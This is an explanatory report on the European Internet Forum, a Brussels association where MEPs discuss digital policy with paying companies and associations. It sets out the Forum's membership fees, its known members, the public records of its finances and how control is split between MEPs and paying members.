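# Who pays for the European Internet Forum: its members, their fees and the public record

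## What is the European Internet Forum, and what does membership cost?

The European Internet Forum (EIF, or "the Forum") is a non-profit association in Brussels in which Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) discuss digital policy, including the regulation of artificial intelligence, with companies, trade associations and other interest groups. MEPs join free of charge. Companies and associations pay an annual fee, which in 2026 ranges from €550 for a body such as a university to €11,000 for a large company. The Forum says these fees are its only source of funding.

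### Origin and purpose

Three MEPs from different political groups founded the European Internet Forum in March 2000: James Elles from the United Kingdom, Erika Mann from Germany and Elly Plooij-van Gorsel from the Netherlands. The association's web page *Political Leadership for Digital Society* gives this account, and the statutes on the same page list all three as founding members. The association was called the European Internet Foundation until 2014. It is a Belgian non-profit association (*association sans but lucratif*, or ASBL). Companyweb's *European Internet Forum*, an entry in a Belgian company database, gives 28 March 2000 as the date of establishment.

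Companies funded the forum from the start. Lewell (2000), in *Euro MPs Create e-Policy Think Tank*, reported on 21 February 2000 that more than fifty MEPs would launch the foundation the next day. Lewell also reported that a small group of leading European e-companies was financing it and that it would welcome support from other companies. The public launch came about five weeks before the legal one.

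A second account credits Peter Linton, a senior consultant at the lobbying firm Burson-Marsteller, with setting up the foundation. It comes from *Lobbying under the radar* (2011), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The report cites the firm's own website. Both accounts can be true, since three MEPs can be the legal founders of something that a consultant organised. The firm was also running the association's secretariat in 2007, according to *Overview of European Parliament Forums* (2007), a survey by the Association of Accredited Lobbyists to the European Parliament (AALEP).

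The statutes define the Forum's purpose as stimulating public discussion with stakeholders and contributing to "appropriate public policies" that promote the development and use of information and communication technologies, above all the internet. The Forum therefore favours the spread of these technologies, but under its by-laws it takes no position on specific policy issues.

The European Internet Forum mainly organises debates. An MEP volunteers to host each one and has the final say on its focus, speakers and agenda, while a company or association volunteers to coordinate the preparations and draft a short introduction. A typical example in the Forum's own records is a lunch debate on encryption, data protection and law enforcement, held on 18 February 2020. MEPs Patrick Breyer and Rasmus Andresen hosted it, and the speakers included the president of a trade association of internet providers,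 a fellow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and a European Commission official.

The Forum also takes MEPs on study visits. In July 2016 fifteen of them toured Silicon Valley for four days on a trip the Forum organised with EU40, a network of younger MEPs. Under the current by-laws, the Forum does not pay for MEPs' travel or hotels on such visits unless its Governing Board approves an exception. It may pay for meals, shared transport and entrance tickets, but it must tell MEPs when these are worth more than €150, because MEPs must then declare them.

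The EU Internet Forum is a different body with almost the same name. It is part of the European Commission's work on home affairs and brings together national governments, EU institutions and agencies, and technology companies to deal with illegal content online. At its meeting of 4 June 2024, Amazon, SoundCloud, Mistral AI, Dailymotion and a civil society organisation joined the 17 digital companies already taking part, according to Agence Europe's *Fight against illegal content, five new organisations join EU Internet Forum*. A company can belong to both bodies. Amazon, for example, was already on AALEP's 2007 list of Business members of the MEPs' association. "Internet Forum" in a company's list of memberships could therefore mean either one. The fees below concern only the association that the MEPs founded.

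### The three kinds of member

Political members are sitting MEPs who endorse the Forum's purpose. They pay nothing, and their membership ends automatically when they leave the Parliament. They can host events and sit on the Steering Committee, which sets the Forum's strategy and approves its programme. They cannot sit on the Governing Board or vote on the budget or the accounts.

Business members are companies. The statutes require them to be "widely represented in Europe", which the by-laws define as economic activity in at least three EU member states. Associate members are trade associations, non-governmental organisations, academic institutions and similar bodies. To join, both kinds of organisation must appear in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of those who seek to influence EU policy, and their representatives must be able to enter the Parliament's premises on their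 own. An applicant therefore needs an established lobbying presence in Brussels before it can join, which may be harder for a small NGO than paying the fee.

Law firms and consultancies cannot normally join in their own right. A consultant may take part on behalf of a client that is a member, but only under the client's name. Without a rule like this, a consultancy could pay a single fee and represent all its clients. The Steering Committee can make exceptions, notably for firms that provide professional computing services.

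All members, including MEPs, belong to the Programming Committee, which proposes events, and can volunteer to help prepare particular debates. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, so an NGO that pays €550 has the same voting power there as a company that pays €11,000. However, the two paying groups do not have equal shares of the seats on the Governing Board.

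Some people attend without belonging to any of these categories. The Forum invites officials from the EU institutions, national representations and regulators, and people from think-tanks and universities, as regular guests called "EIF Friends". Former MEPs who were Political members may attend events on request, except internal meetings.

### What members pay

The Governing Board sets the fees each year. The European Internet Forum's by-laws list the fees for 2026, and article 31 of its statutes sets the ceilings. AALEP gives the earlier scale, which the Forum's management agreed in January 2005 and applied until the end of 2007.

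| Member | Annual fee, 2005–2007 | Annual fee, 2026 | Ceiling in the statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEP | none | none | no fee permitted |
| Company, standard fee | €10,000 | €11,000 | €20,000 |
| Small or medium-sized company | €2,000 | €2,200 | €20,000 |
| Association with corporate members | €2,000, or €1,000 if one of those companies was itself an EIF member | €2,200 | €4,000 |
| Association without corporate members | €500 | €550 | €4,000 |

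To qualify for the lower company fee, a business must have fewer than 250 employees and either an annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. In addition, a larger company may own no more than one third of its capital, directly or indirectly. The by-laws cite the European Commission's 2003 recommendation on the definition of small and medium-sized enterprises for all these conditions. The staff, turnover and balance sheet figures come from that recommendation, but the one-third rule seems to be left over from the Forum's own 2005 scale. It is looser than the recommendation, under which the owner's size normally counts once its stake reaches 25 per cent.

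Above that limit, every company pays the standard fee of €11,000, so one that takes on its 250th employee moves up from €2,200. The standard fee is one five-thousandth of turnover for a business with sales of €55 million, and about one nine-millionth for one with sales of €100 billion. Both can probably afford it easily, but it is a heavier burden on the mid-sized company.

The gap between companies and associations is wider. One large company pays as much as five trade associations, or twenty associations without corporate members, such as NGOs. The Forum's budget therefore depends far more on keeping large companies than on attracting associations.

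An association's fee depends on whether it has companies among its members, not on how large those companies are. A trade association representing the world's largest technology firms pays €2,200, the same as one representing a few dozen small firms. A large company can therefore pay the full fee in its own name and also be represented by several trade associations, each paying a fifth as much. The 2005 scale halved an association's fee if one of its member companies had already joined the Forum. That discount no longer exists, and an association that received it would now pay more than twice as much.

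The Governing Board may also exempt certain categories of Associate member from paying. The 2026 schedule lists no such category, so the Board would have to decide any exemption separately. The standard company fee and the fee for associations with corporate members are each 55 per cent of their ceilings, so the Board could raise both by about 80 per cent without changing the statutes.

### When members pay

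The Forum must tell its paying members the next year's fees by 31 October. It sends the bills in the first quarter, and payment is due by 1 April. New members pay a pro rata fee for their first year, counted from the day the Forum notifies them of their membership. A large company that joined at the start of July 2026 would owe about €5,500 for that year.

After that, membership renews every January unless the member resigns by 1 November, according to the European Internet Forum's membership page. If the Board announces a fee increase on the last permitted day, a member has one day to resign before it is bound for another year. The rules that AALEP recorded in 2007 gave members more time. The association had to announce its fees three months before the end of the year, and members could resign with two months' notice. A member that leaves during the year gets no refund, because the statutes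 make the full annual fee payable whatever the reason for leaving. A member that has not paid within a month of a reminder counts as having withdrawn.

### How the fees have changed

Each of the main membership fees is exactly 10 per cent higher in 2026 than it was in 2005. The increase came after 2009, since Corporate Europe Observatory's *MEP-Industry fora* (2009) still lists fees of €10,000 for Business members and €500 to €2,000 for Associate members. Euro area consumer prices have risen far more than 10 per cent since 2005, so membership has become cheaper in real terms for everyone except the associations that lost their discount.

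Other forums that bring MEPs and industry together offer a rough comparison, though the figures are old. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobbying under the radar continues* (2015) lists annual fees of €8,000 in 2014 for the European Parliamentary Financial Services Forum, at least €7,000 for the European Energy Forum and €4,750 in 2015 for Financial Future, a smaller discussion group on financial policy. Unless the European Internet Forum had cut its standard fee since 2009, it charged more than all three. Some forums have charged companies even more, as much as €25,000 according to AALEP in 2007.

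At some of these forums, companies also sponsor individual dinners and debates, so the annual fee is only part of what they spend. The European Internet Forum says that it accepts no sponsorship for specific activities. If it keeps to that rule, the fee is all a member pays the Forum, though members also put staff time into preparing events.

The 2027 fees do not appear to be public. The Board had to communicate them by the end of October 2026, but the statutes require it to inform only the members concerned, so it may have met the deadline without publishing them. The 2026 schedule is the latest available to outsiders.

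The European Internet Forum says, both in its description of itself and on its membership page, that it is financed "exclusively" by the fees of Business and Associate members. But in the description that AALEP printed in 2007, which seems to follow the foundation's own wording, the fees financed it "primarily".

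## Which companies and associations belong to it?

The European Internet Forum says it has more than 100 member organisations in addition to its MEPs. Its website has full lists of its Business and Associate members, where readers can check a particular name. Other records confirm 27 members, of which 15 are companies and 12 are associations or other non-profit bodies. Most are large technology and telecoms companies, or trade associations that represent such companies.

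The 27 are not a representative sample. Many appear in the records because they held or sought a seat on the Governing Board, which requires staff in Brussels with time to spare, and others because they joined recently. A small company or NGO that pays its fee and attends the occasional debate is less likely to appear, so the counts below are a poor guide to proportions in the whole membership.

### The companies

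Seven of the 15 companies had a representative on the Board in January 2026, according to the European Internet Forum's *The driving forces behind our Forum*. Parts of that page are out of date (it names two different MEPs as current chair of the Steering Committee), so one or two of the companies may have changed their representative or left. Only members can put forward candidates for the Board, and three more of the companies did so in 2024. The Forum's *Business membership candidates* lists candidates from Amazon and ServiceNow, and notes that Okta's candidate had withdrawn. The remaining five companies joined in 2025.

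| Company | Main business | Headquarters | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Telecoms | France | On the Board, January 2026 |
| Telefónica | Telecoms | Spain | On the Board, January 2026 |
| Vodafone | Telecoms | United Kingdom | On the Board, January 2026 |
| TIM | Telecoms | Italy | Joined July 2025 |
| Cisco | Network equipment | United States | On the Board, January 2026 |
| InterDigital | Wireless and video technology | United States | On the Board, January 2026 |
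| Qualcomm | Chips | United States | On the Board, January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud and AI | United States | On the Board, January 2026 |
| Amazon | Online retail, cloud and AI | United States | Board candidate, 2024 |
| Okta | Login and identity software | United States | Board candidate, 2024 (withdrew) |
| ServiceNow | Business software | United States | Board candidate, 2024 |
| OpenAI | AI | United States | Joined April 2025 |
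| Pinterest | Online platform | United States | Joined April 2025 |
| Mastercard | Payments | United States | Joined April 2025 |
| Giesecke+Devrient | Payment and security technology | Germany | Joined April 2025 |

Ten of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, four in the EU and one in the United Kingdom. All four telecoms operators are European, and every software, platform, AI and chip company in the table is American. Giesecke+Devrient is the only EU company listed that is not a telecoms operator.

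OpenAI is the only member named in these records whose main business is developing AI models, although Microsoft and Amazon develop them too. The records do not establish whether Google, Meta, Anthropic or Mistral AI belongs. Mistral AI joined a different body, the European Commission's EU Internet Forum, in 2024, according to Agence Europe. For 2026, the records list existing members but no new ones.

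An older list gives some idea of how the membership has changed. *European Internet Foundation*, an entry in SourceWatch, an online encyclopedia about lobbying, lists about twenty early Business members. The undated list probably comes from between 2001 and 2004, because it includes Accenture, which took that name in 2001, and the entry describes Elly Plooij-van Gorsel, who left the Parliament in 2004, as a key member. Eight of the companies were European telecoms operators, and others were European manufacturers and software firms such as Ericsson, Siemens and SAP. The few American companies included Microsoft and VeriSign.

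Microsoft, Telefónica, France Telecom (now Orange) and Telecom Italia (now trading as TIM) appear on both the old list and the new one. TIM joined in July 2025, so it seems to have left the Forum and later returned.

### The associations

Five of the 12 confirmed Associate members had a representative on the Board in January 2026. The European Internet Forum's *2026 Associate members candidates* lists candidates from four others for a vacant Associate seat. A tenth, DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, gave the Forum as its only affiliation in its April 2024 Transparency Register entry, according to *DOT Europe* on LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data. The other two joined in February 2025.

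| Associate member | What it is or represents | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE | Technology companies and national trade associations | Board candidate, 2026 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Technology companies | Board candidate, 2026 |
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Technology companies | Board candidate, 2026 |
| IFPI | Record companies | Board candidate, 2026 |
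| eco | Internet companies | On the Board, January 2026 |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Small and medium-sized digital companies | On the Board, January 2026 |
| Association of Commercial Television and Video on Demand Services in Europe | Broadcasters and streaming services | On the Board, January 2026 |
| European VOD Coalition | Video-on-demand services | Joined February 2025 |
| Coalition for Open Digital Ecosystems (CODE) | Technology companies that favour open platforms | Joined February 2025 |
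| DOT Europe | Internet companies | Register entry, April 2024 |
| ICANN | Coordinator of the internet's domain name system | On the Board, January 2026 |
| Creative Commons | Non-profit behind free copyright licences | On the Board, January 2026 |

Ten of the 12 associations represent businesses, whose interests differ. Record companies and internet platforms have often opposed each other over copyright, and small software firms may want rules that large ones resist. The media industry has a larger presence in the Forum than the table of companies shows, because three of the associations represent music, television or streaming businesses.

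ICANN and Creative Commons are the two confirmed members from outside industry. Neither is a consumer organisation. Creative Commons comes closest to a digital rights group, because it promotes open access to culture and knowledge. The records do not confirm that BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, or European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, belongs to the Forum, but they do not list every member. Such groups can speak at debates without joining, so speaking at one is not evidence of membership.

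### How one company can be present twice

Cisco belongs to the Forum both directly and through the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, of which it is a corporate member. Chris Gow, who represents Cisco on the Forum's Board, previously spent four years on DIGITALEUROPE's board.

This gives Cisco two routes into the same discussion. It can propose a debate or help prepare one in its own name, and DIGITALEUROPE can do the same on behalf of its members. Each also has a vote in the General Assembly. The route through DIGITALEUROPE is much weaker because Cisco shares it with many others. DIGITALEUROPE's *Mission & Values* gives its membership as 134 corporations and 45 national trade associations, so its position on a contested issue is likely to be a compromise. A company that also belongs to one of those national associations can have a third route.

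Other large companies probably also belong to the Forum both directly and through its member associations. The undated list *lobby network top 20*, by the German watchdog group LobbyControl, collects the EU affiliations that 20 top companies declared in the Transparency Register. Its 236 entries, some of them duplicates, include the Forum and six of its 12 confirmed Associate members: CCIA, CODE, DIGITALEUROPE, DOT Europe, eco and ITI. The list does not link affiliations to particular companies, so it cannot show how many of the 20 belong in both ways.

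For a single company, the register entry is a better guide. Microsoft's entry for the 2024 financial year, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation*, lists at least sixteen organisations under the letters A to C alone. They include trade associations, think-tanks and a European political party, and the entry covers partnerships and sponsorships as well as memberships. The Forum is one of many places where a company of this size can meet policymakers.

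A register entry can confirm an overlap but cannot rule one out, because some organisations leave out memberships that the register's guidelines ask them to list. Max Bank of LobbyControl complained to the register's secretariat that Apple had left out three organisations whose own websites named it as a member (*Beschwerden Lobbyregistersekretariat*). The associations' entries can be just as incomplete. ITI describes its members as "the world's leading innovation companies", but its February 2024 entry, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *ITI*, lists no member organisations.

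### Who may not join

The ban on law firms and consultancies also covers former MEPs and officials who advise clients for a living. Besides the exception for computing firms, the Steering Committee can make one for an applicant that brings something "uniquely valuable" to the Forum. The early list includes Accenture and at least one other name that looks like a consultancy, which suggests that the rule was looser at first or did not yet exist.

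If a former MEP who was a Political member of the European Internet Forum goes to work for an organisation that might be expected to join, the Forum's by-laws require them to make "reasonable efforts" to bring it in.

An online service can probably meet the three-country minimum for companies easily, because the by-laws do not mention offices or staff. The minimum excludes a software firm that sells only in, say, Germany and Austria, so such a firm would need an association to represent it.

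Companies must also pass a test of values. The values listed in the by-laws include transparency, inclusion, human rights, democratic decision-making and the competitiveness of European business. The Governing Board and the Steering Committee are supposed to check a company's corporate purpose, its owners and executives, and its conduct. Possible grounds for refusal include corruption, tax evasion, collusion with political regimes and unfair competition against European companies.

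The by-laws do not say how much proof any of this requires. An accusation of tax evasion or unfair competition might be enough, or the company might have to lose a court case first. The two bodies therefore have wide discretion, although the by-laws tell them to act transparently and without discrimination. They may also take geopolitics into account and stop accepting companies from a particular country. The by-laws name no country, but say that a company involved in military action against NATO could "hardly stay".

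The values test applies only to companies. An association has to be "likely to contribute constructively" to the Forum's purpose, and the by-laws do not require anyone to examine the companies it represents. A company that failed the test could still be represented through a trade association.

The Steering Committee proposes new members and the Governing Board decides whether to admit them. Rejected applicants must receive the main reasons and can appeal to the General Assembly. The by-laws recommend a yearly review of existing Business members against the same criteria as applicants. The General Assembly can expel a member by a two-thirds majority after hearing the member's case, and the Governing Board can suspend the member's rights in the meantime.

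### The limit on companies from outside the EU's circle

The by-laws also allow the Governing Board or the Steering Committee to cap the number of Business members from countries that are not "EU-associated" if these companies become "too dominant". The by-laws set the "ultimate limit" at one third of the Forum's members, because a third of the members could block changes to the statutes.

The by-laws define "EU-associated" very loosely, covering the EU member states, "associated countries" and "other countries endorsing the EU values". They do not define "associated countries", which in EU usage can mean countries with an association agreement or countries that take part in the EU's research programme. They also do not specify who decides whether a country endorses EU values, or how.

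The status of the United States is therefore unclear, and ten of the 15 confirmed companies have their headquarters there. The limit does not affect them if the Board considers that the United States endorses EU values, but otherwise it could keep out the next American company. Whether a company is EU-associated depends only on where its headquarters are, so one run from Dublin qualifies even if its owner is in China. The values test, which covers a company's ultimate owners, might still exclude it.

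Even on the strict reading, the limit may be hard to reach, because the statutes count MEPs and associations as members alongside companies. If the Forum had 60 companies, 45 associations and 75 MEPs, one third of the members would be 60, so every company could come from a country that is not EU-associated. ITI, which has its head office in Washington, would not count towards the limit because it is an Associate member.

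The limit also doesn't fully protect against a blocking minority. Changing the statutes takes two thirds of the votes cast, not of all members, and if too few members attend the first meeting, a second can decide with any number present. If 40 votes were cast, 14 could block a change. Changing the Forum's purpose or dissolving it takes four fifths of the votes, so nine out of 40 could block either.

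## What do public records show about the Forum's money?

No public record appears to give the European Internet Forum's total income. An estimate based on its fees and approximate number of members is roughly €550,000 to €750,000 a year, most of it from large companies. Official records contain some detail about the help the Forum gives MEPs and about what its members must declare, but they do not show how much any one member paid.

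### The EU Transparency Register

The Forum had an entry in the EU Transparency Register on 1 October 2015. Corporate Europe Observatory checked 19 forums of MEPs and industry on that date and rated the Forum's disclosure "moderate", the best rating it gave any of them. Six years earlier, the Observatory had found no sign that any such forum had registered.

It is unclear what the Forum declares today, but it probably still has an entry in the register. It holds breakfast and lunch events on the Parliament's premises, where outside organisations may support or co-host the events of unofficial MEP groups only if they are registered.

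The contents of an entry depend on the kind of interest an organisation represents. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, an organisation that promotes commercial interests, whether its own or its members', estimates its annual spending on influencing EU policy and gives the figure as a range. It does not have to state its income or name its funders. An organisation that does not represent commercial interests must declare its exact total budget, main types of funding and largest contributors. Both must also declare any EU grants, list their members and say how many people work on influencing policy.

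Either set of rules could apply to the Forum. It is a non-profit, but the guidelines treat a non-profit as commercial if it represents the collective interests of businesses. The Forum could argue that it represents no specific interests and has a non-commercial purpose. If the decision depended on its membership instead, the Forum would qualify as non-commercial only if at least half of its members were non-commercial. Trade associations would probably count as commercial, so a Forum with 95 companies and trade associations would need at least 95 MEPs, NGOs and similar members, assuming MEPs count towards the total.

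Even the stricter rules would probably not reveal what each company pays. A non-commercial organisation must name a contributor only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10 per cent of the organisation's total budget. The Forum's standard company fee of €11,000 meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if the budget is below €110,000. With a budget of €600,000, the Forum would have to name only those who gave more than €60,000, which is three times the highest fee its statutes allow. If its entry did name a contributor, that would be a strong sign that the Forum had received money beyond the normal fees.

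A low figure in the register might cover only the Forum's lobbying costs, so it would not prove that the Forum has a small budget. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database run by the campaign group Transparency International EU, warns that comparing commercial and non-commercial entries is "factually misleading" for this reason.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Financial Future, a discussion group on financial policy, declared less than €9,999 in lobbying costs for the year to July 2014. But the consultancy that ran its secretariat declared between €100,000 and €199,999 in income from it for 2014. By contrast, the Forum for Mobility and Society, a similar group for the car industry, declared a 2014 budget of €95,000 and said all of it came from members.

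Organisations write their own entries and must update them every year. Past declarations stay available on the EU's open data portal, so a researcher could trace what the Forum has declared over time.

### The annual accounts

The Forum's statutes require it to produce audited accounts every year. The Governing Board must submit them to the General Assembly before 15 May, and an auditor chosen by the Assembly must report on them. The paying members then vote on whether to approve them.

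The statutes do not require the Forum to publish its accounts. Members can read the Assembly's minutes at the registered office, and outsiders can ask for its decisions by mail. However, a decision to approve the accounts need not include them.

Companyweb lists no financial statements or turnover for the Forum, whose enterprise number is 0473.192.328. The five official publications it lists, dated between August 2021 and October 2025, all concern resignations and appointments. Companyweb also lists one full-time employee, but says elsewhere on the same page that staff information may be unavailable. The Forum's by-laws provide for a Director General and at least one other staff member.

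The Forum may still have followed the filing rules, since its accounts could be in its court file in Brussels. In Belgium, small associations generally file their accounts with the clerk of the local enterprise court, while larger ones file with the National Bank. A commercial database that relies on the National Bank's records would miss the court filings. The size test covers staff and assets as well as income, so an association with few employees may count as small even if it takes in several hundred thousand euros a year.

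Another possible source is the finance section of *European Internet Forum (EIF)*, a profile by the Union of International Associations, but only subscribers can read that section.

### The Parliament's register of support

MEPs who belong to unofficial groups must declare the outside support those groups receive. The European Parliament's *Register of unofficial groupings declaring support received* has an entry for the European Internet Forum dated 7 May 2025, made by the MEP Marina Kaljurand. It lists two kinds of support:

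- staff help with organising events and sending emails
- money for breakfast or lunch events in the Parliament throughout the year.

The entry names the European Internet Forum as both the group that receives this support and the organisation that provides it. This makes some sense if the group is the Forum's MEPs and the provider is the association, with its office and bank account. But the companies pay their fees to the association, which then pays for the breakfasts, and the register records only the association's payment, not the companies' fees.

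The entry gives no amounts, which is normal for this register. Of the 18 groups listed, only the European Policy Ceramics Forum has a figure, €5,000 from the European Ceramic Industry Association for two breakfasts and a yearly event. The register therefore shows that the European Internet Forum spends money on events for MEPs, but not how much.

### What the members declare

The Forum's members must name it in their own register entries, but they do not have to state the fee. DOT Europe's entry, for example, gives total lobbying costs of €700,000 to €799,999 for 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *european digital media association*. At the 2026 rate, an association of this kind would pay €2,200, which is about 0.3 per cent of that total and too small to detect in a range €100,000 wide.

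Members might not count the whole fee as a lobbying cost, because the EU Transparency Register tells them to include it only in proportion to how much of an association's work aims to influence EU policy. If a large company decided that half of the Forum's work did so, it would add €5,500 to its lobbying costs. Another member could choose a very different share, because the Forum takes no positions of its own.

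The fee is a very small part of what a large technology company spends in Brussels. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* reports that such companies now spend record amounts on EU lobbying. If a company declared lobbying spending of €5 million a year, for example, the full €11,000 fee would be 0.22 per cent of that. The staff who attend the Forum's debates almost certainly cost such a company more than its membership.

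### How much the fees bring in

The Forum's income from fees can be worked out from the number of members at each rate:

**Fee income = €11,000 × large companies + €2,200 × (small companies + associations with corporate members) + €550 × other associations**

Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar calculation in 2009, when the association had 37 Business members and 46 Associate members. It was slightly too confident in putting the annual budget "well above" €400,000. If all 37 companies paid the standard fee of €10,000, they contributed €370,000. The associations paid between €500 and €2,000 each, adding between €23,000 and €92,000. The total was therefore between €393,000 and €462,000, or less if some companies paid the reduced fee.

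The Forum now has more than 100 member organisations. A reader could count the names on its website, but would still have to work out which companies qualify as small and which associations have corporate members. The table gives two illustrations for a Forum with 105 paying members. The membership numbers in it are assumptions.

| | More companies | More trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 60 | 40 |
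| Small companies | 10 | 10 |
| Associations with corporate members | 25 | 45 |
| Other associations | 10 | 10 |
| **Annual fee income** | **€742,500** | **€566,500** |
| **Share from large companies** | **89%** | **78%** |

The second illustration replaces 20 large companies with 20 trade associations. Each replacement costs the Forum €8,800, which accounts for the whole €176,000 difference.

The lower figure may be the better guide, because companies made up 45 per cent of the paying members in 2009, close to the 48 per cent in the second illustration and well below the 67 per cent in the first. The balance may have changed since then. Both figures also assume that every member pays in full for the whole year, so actual income could be somewhat lower.

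Large companies provide most of the money in both cases. Even if only 20 of the 105 members were large companies and all the others paid €2,200, the large companies would still provide 54 per cent of the fees.

Either total would make the Forum fairly large for a group of this kind. Schmoland (2025), in *MEP-led lobby organisations*, puts the membership fees of the Kangaroo Group, one of the oldest forums of MEPs and industry, at up to €160,000 a year. The Transatlantic Policy Network, which brings together companies, MEPs and members of the US Congress, declared about €500,000 in EU lobbying costs for 2014, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Its members provided all of that money.

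### Are fees the only income?

No public record outright contradicts the Forum's claim that it is funded only by its members' fees, but there are reasons not to treat that claim as a complete account.

The older wording, "primarily", appears in the 2007 description and in an undated one on the website futureworlds.eu. The undated description uses the association's current name, so the older wording probably lasted until at least 2014. Neither description identifies any other source of money. The later change to "exclusively" could mean that the Forum gave up some other income, or only that someone tidied the text.

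The by-laws also allow the Forum to hold savings and investments and collect interest on them. If it has reserves, it probably earns a little income that does not come directly from fees. This income would hardly matter to anyone worried about corporate influence, but the audited accounts would show it.

In 2024, two candidates for the Governing Board described company support for the Forum's trips in statements that the European Internet Forum published. Chris Gow said that Cisco had supported delegations to Israel, Mobile World Congress (the mobile industry's annual trade fair in Barcelona) and Transatlantic Week (a series of meetings between politicians and businesses from the EU and the United States). Fabrizio Porrino said that ServiceNow had supported delegations to all three, as well as events on AI, sustainability, startups and skills.

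Neither candidate explained what "supporting" meant. Both were asking other members for votes, so they had a reason to make their companies' involvement sound substantial. They may have meant that their companies:

- paid the Forum towards the cost of a trip
- paid hotels, restaurants or other suppliers directly
- hosted the delegation at an office or exhibition stand
- provided speakers or staff time.

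The European Internet Forum's ban covers "individual sponsorship for specific activities". If one company paid the Forum towards a particular trip, this would seem to break the ban, and fees would not be the Forum's only income. The wording leaves some doubt about whether several companies could sponsor a trip together. The Forum could accept in-kind support, such as a company hosting a visit or providing a speaker, and still say truthfully that all its money comes from fees. A company's direct payment to a hotel or restaurant is harder to classify, because the money would pay for the Forum's activities without passing through its accounts.

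Industry bodies can help in similar ways. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association that runs Mobile World Congress, is the Forum's partner for visits there. It could provide passes, meeting rooms or guided tours at little cost. The terms of the partnership do not appear to be public.

Public money may also pay for part of these visits. The Forum does not normally cover MEPs' travel and hotels, so in its by-laws it invites them to use the Parliament's budget for additional travel. As a result, companies do not normally pay through the Forum for the most expensive part of a trip, and the Forum's accounts would show less than the full cost of a study visit.

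The Forum has also supported other organisations' events. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that it was a patron of Transatlantic Week in Washington in July 2015, alongside Allianz, Syngenta and Facebook. Patrons usually contribute money or other help, but Corporate Europe Observatory did not say what the Forum gave.

Two sets of public declarations could show who paid for a particular trip. MEPs must declare their attendance at an event if a third party pays for their travel, accommodation or subsistence. If a company had paid for an MEP's hotel on a delegation to Barcelona, the MEP's declaration should show it. Companies can also describe financial or material support for an unofficial group of MEPs in a text box in their Transparency Register entries, so the entries of Cisco and ServiceNow are worth checking.

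The audited accounts would probably show any cash that companies paid the Forum for trips. They might not show free passes, speakers or hospitality, because an association can receive these without recording any income.

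## What control do the paying members have?

The paying members control the European Internet Forum's money, staff and legal management, while MEPs control most of what happens at its events. The forum describes itself as "led and governed" by its Political members. "Led" is fair, but "governed" is harder to defend because the statutes bar MEPs from the Governing Board, which legally manages the association.

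### Who decides what

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fees | Governing Board | Governing Board |
| Budget and accounts | Governing Board | Business and Associate members in the General Assembly |
| Choice of Director General | Governing Board | Governing Board |
| Membership of the Governing Board | Business and Associate members | General Assembly, including MEPs |
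| Programme of events | All members, then the Steering Committee | Governing Board (final approval) |
| Focus, speakers and agenda of an event | Members who volunteer to help | The MEP leading the event |
| New members | Steering Committee | Governing Board |
| By-laws | Governing Board | Governing Board |

The Governing Board also holds every power that the statutes do not give to another body. The Director General runs the office, recommends a budget and reports to the Board. For transactions above €20,000, the Director General needs a second signature, normally from the Board's chair.

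Most Board members must come from the Business members' list. The by-laws allow up to eight from companies and six from Associate members.

In the General Assembly, MEPs help to elect the Board and choose the auditor, and they can vote to dismiss Board members, but they can only elect the paying members' nominees. Only the paying members vote on the budget. Companies provide most of the money, but the associations could outvote them if there were more associations than companies.

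MEPs have the advantage in the Steering Committee because only they can vote. They also elect its chair, who must be an MEP and is currently Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat. All Board members sit on the committee automatically. In January 2026 it had 13 Board members, ten MEPs and one outsider, the former MEP James Elles. But the committee tries to reach consensus, so it may rarely vote, and companies take part in every discussion.

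### How far the MEPs' control goes

The Steering Committee approves the programme of events, but the statutes then require it to submit the programme to the Governing Board for "final approval". If the Board disagrees with a recommendation, its chair must explain why and the Steering Committee must reconsider. The rules leave open what happens if the two still disagree. The Board would probably prevail, because it holds the remaining powers and manages the money. No such dispute appears in the public record.

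The Board also makes the final decision on admissions. According to the European Internet Forum's governance page, the Steering Committee "decides on new members", but the statutes take precedence.

The Governing Board could change the rules that give MEPs their strongest powers without asking the General Assembly. Only MEPs can vote in the Steering Committee, and the MEP leading an event has the final say over it, but both rules come from the by-laws, which the Board writes. The statutes do protect some of the MEPs' positions, including that of the Steering Committee chair, who also chairs the General Assembly.

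Paying members also outnumber the MEPs. The European Internet Forum's *Members of European Parliament (MEPs)* listed 56 MEPs in November 2026, compared with more than 100 paying organisations. If every member voted, the MEPs could block a change to the statutes on their own only while the Forum had fewer than 112 paying members. The Assembly could dismiss MEPs from the Steering Committee by a simple majority, although only MEPs could nominate their replacements.

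The MEPs' best protection is that the Forum needs them. Under the statutes, it dissolves if it has fewer than three Political members, and companies would have little reason to keep paying well before membership fell that low. The companies are therefore unlikely to take over openly, since that could drive away the MEPs they pay to meet. They would risk less by influencing smaller decisions, such as whom to hire or how much to spend on a particular activity.

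### The Governing Board and its elections

In January 2026 the Board had seven company representatives, from Qualcomm, Orange, Vodafone, Cisco, InterDigital, Microsoft and Telefónica. Audrey Scozzaro Ferrazzini of Qualcomm chaired it.

The Board also had six representatives of Associate members. Three came from trade associations (eco, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance and the association of commercial broadcasters), one from ICANN and one from Creative Commons. The Forum's list gives no employer for the sixth, Paolo Grassia. At least ten of the 13 Board members therefore worked for companies or trade associations.

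The companies had no real contest in the last full election, in 2024, because only eight candidates remained for eight seats after Okta's candidate withdrew. Each company could vote for up to eight names, so the vote could affect the candidates' ranking but hardly keep anyone off the list. The European Internet Forum's *Board elections 2024* (2024) shows that all eight went forward to the General Assembly, together with six Associate candidates. If the Assembly had rejected a list, the group that drew it up would have had to vote again.

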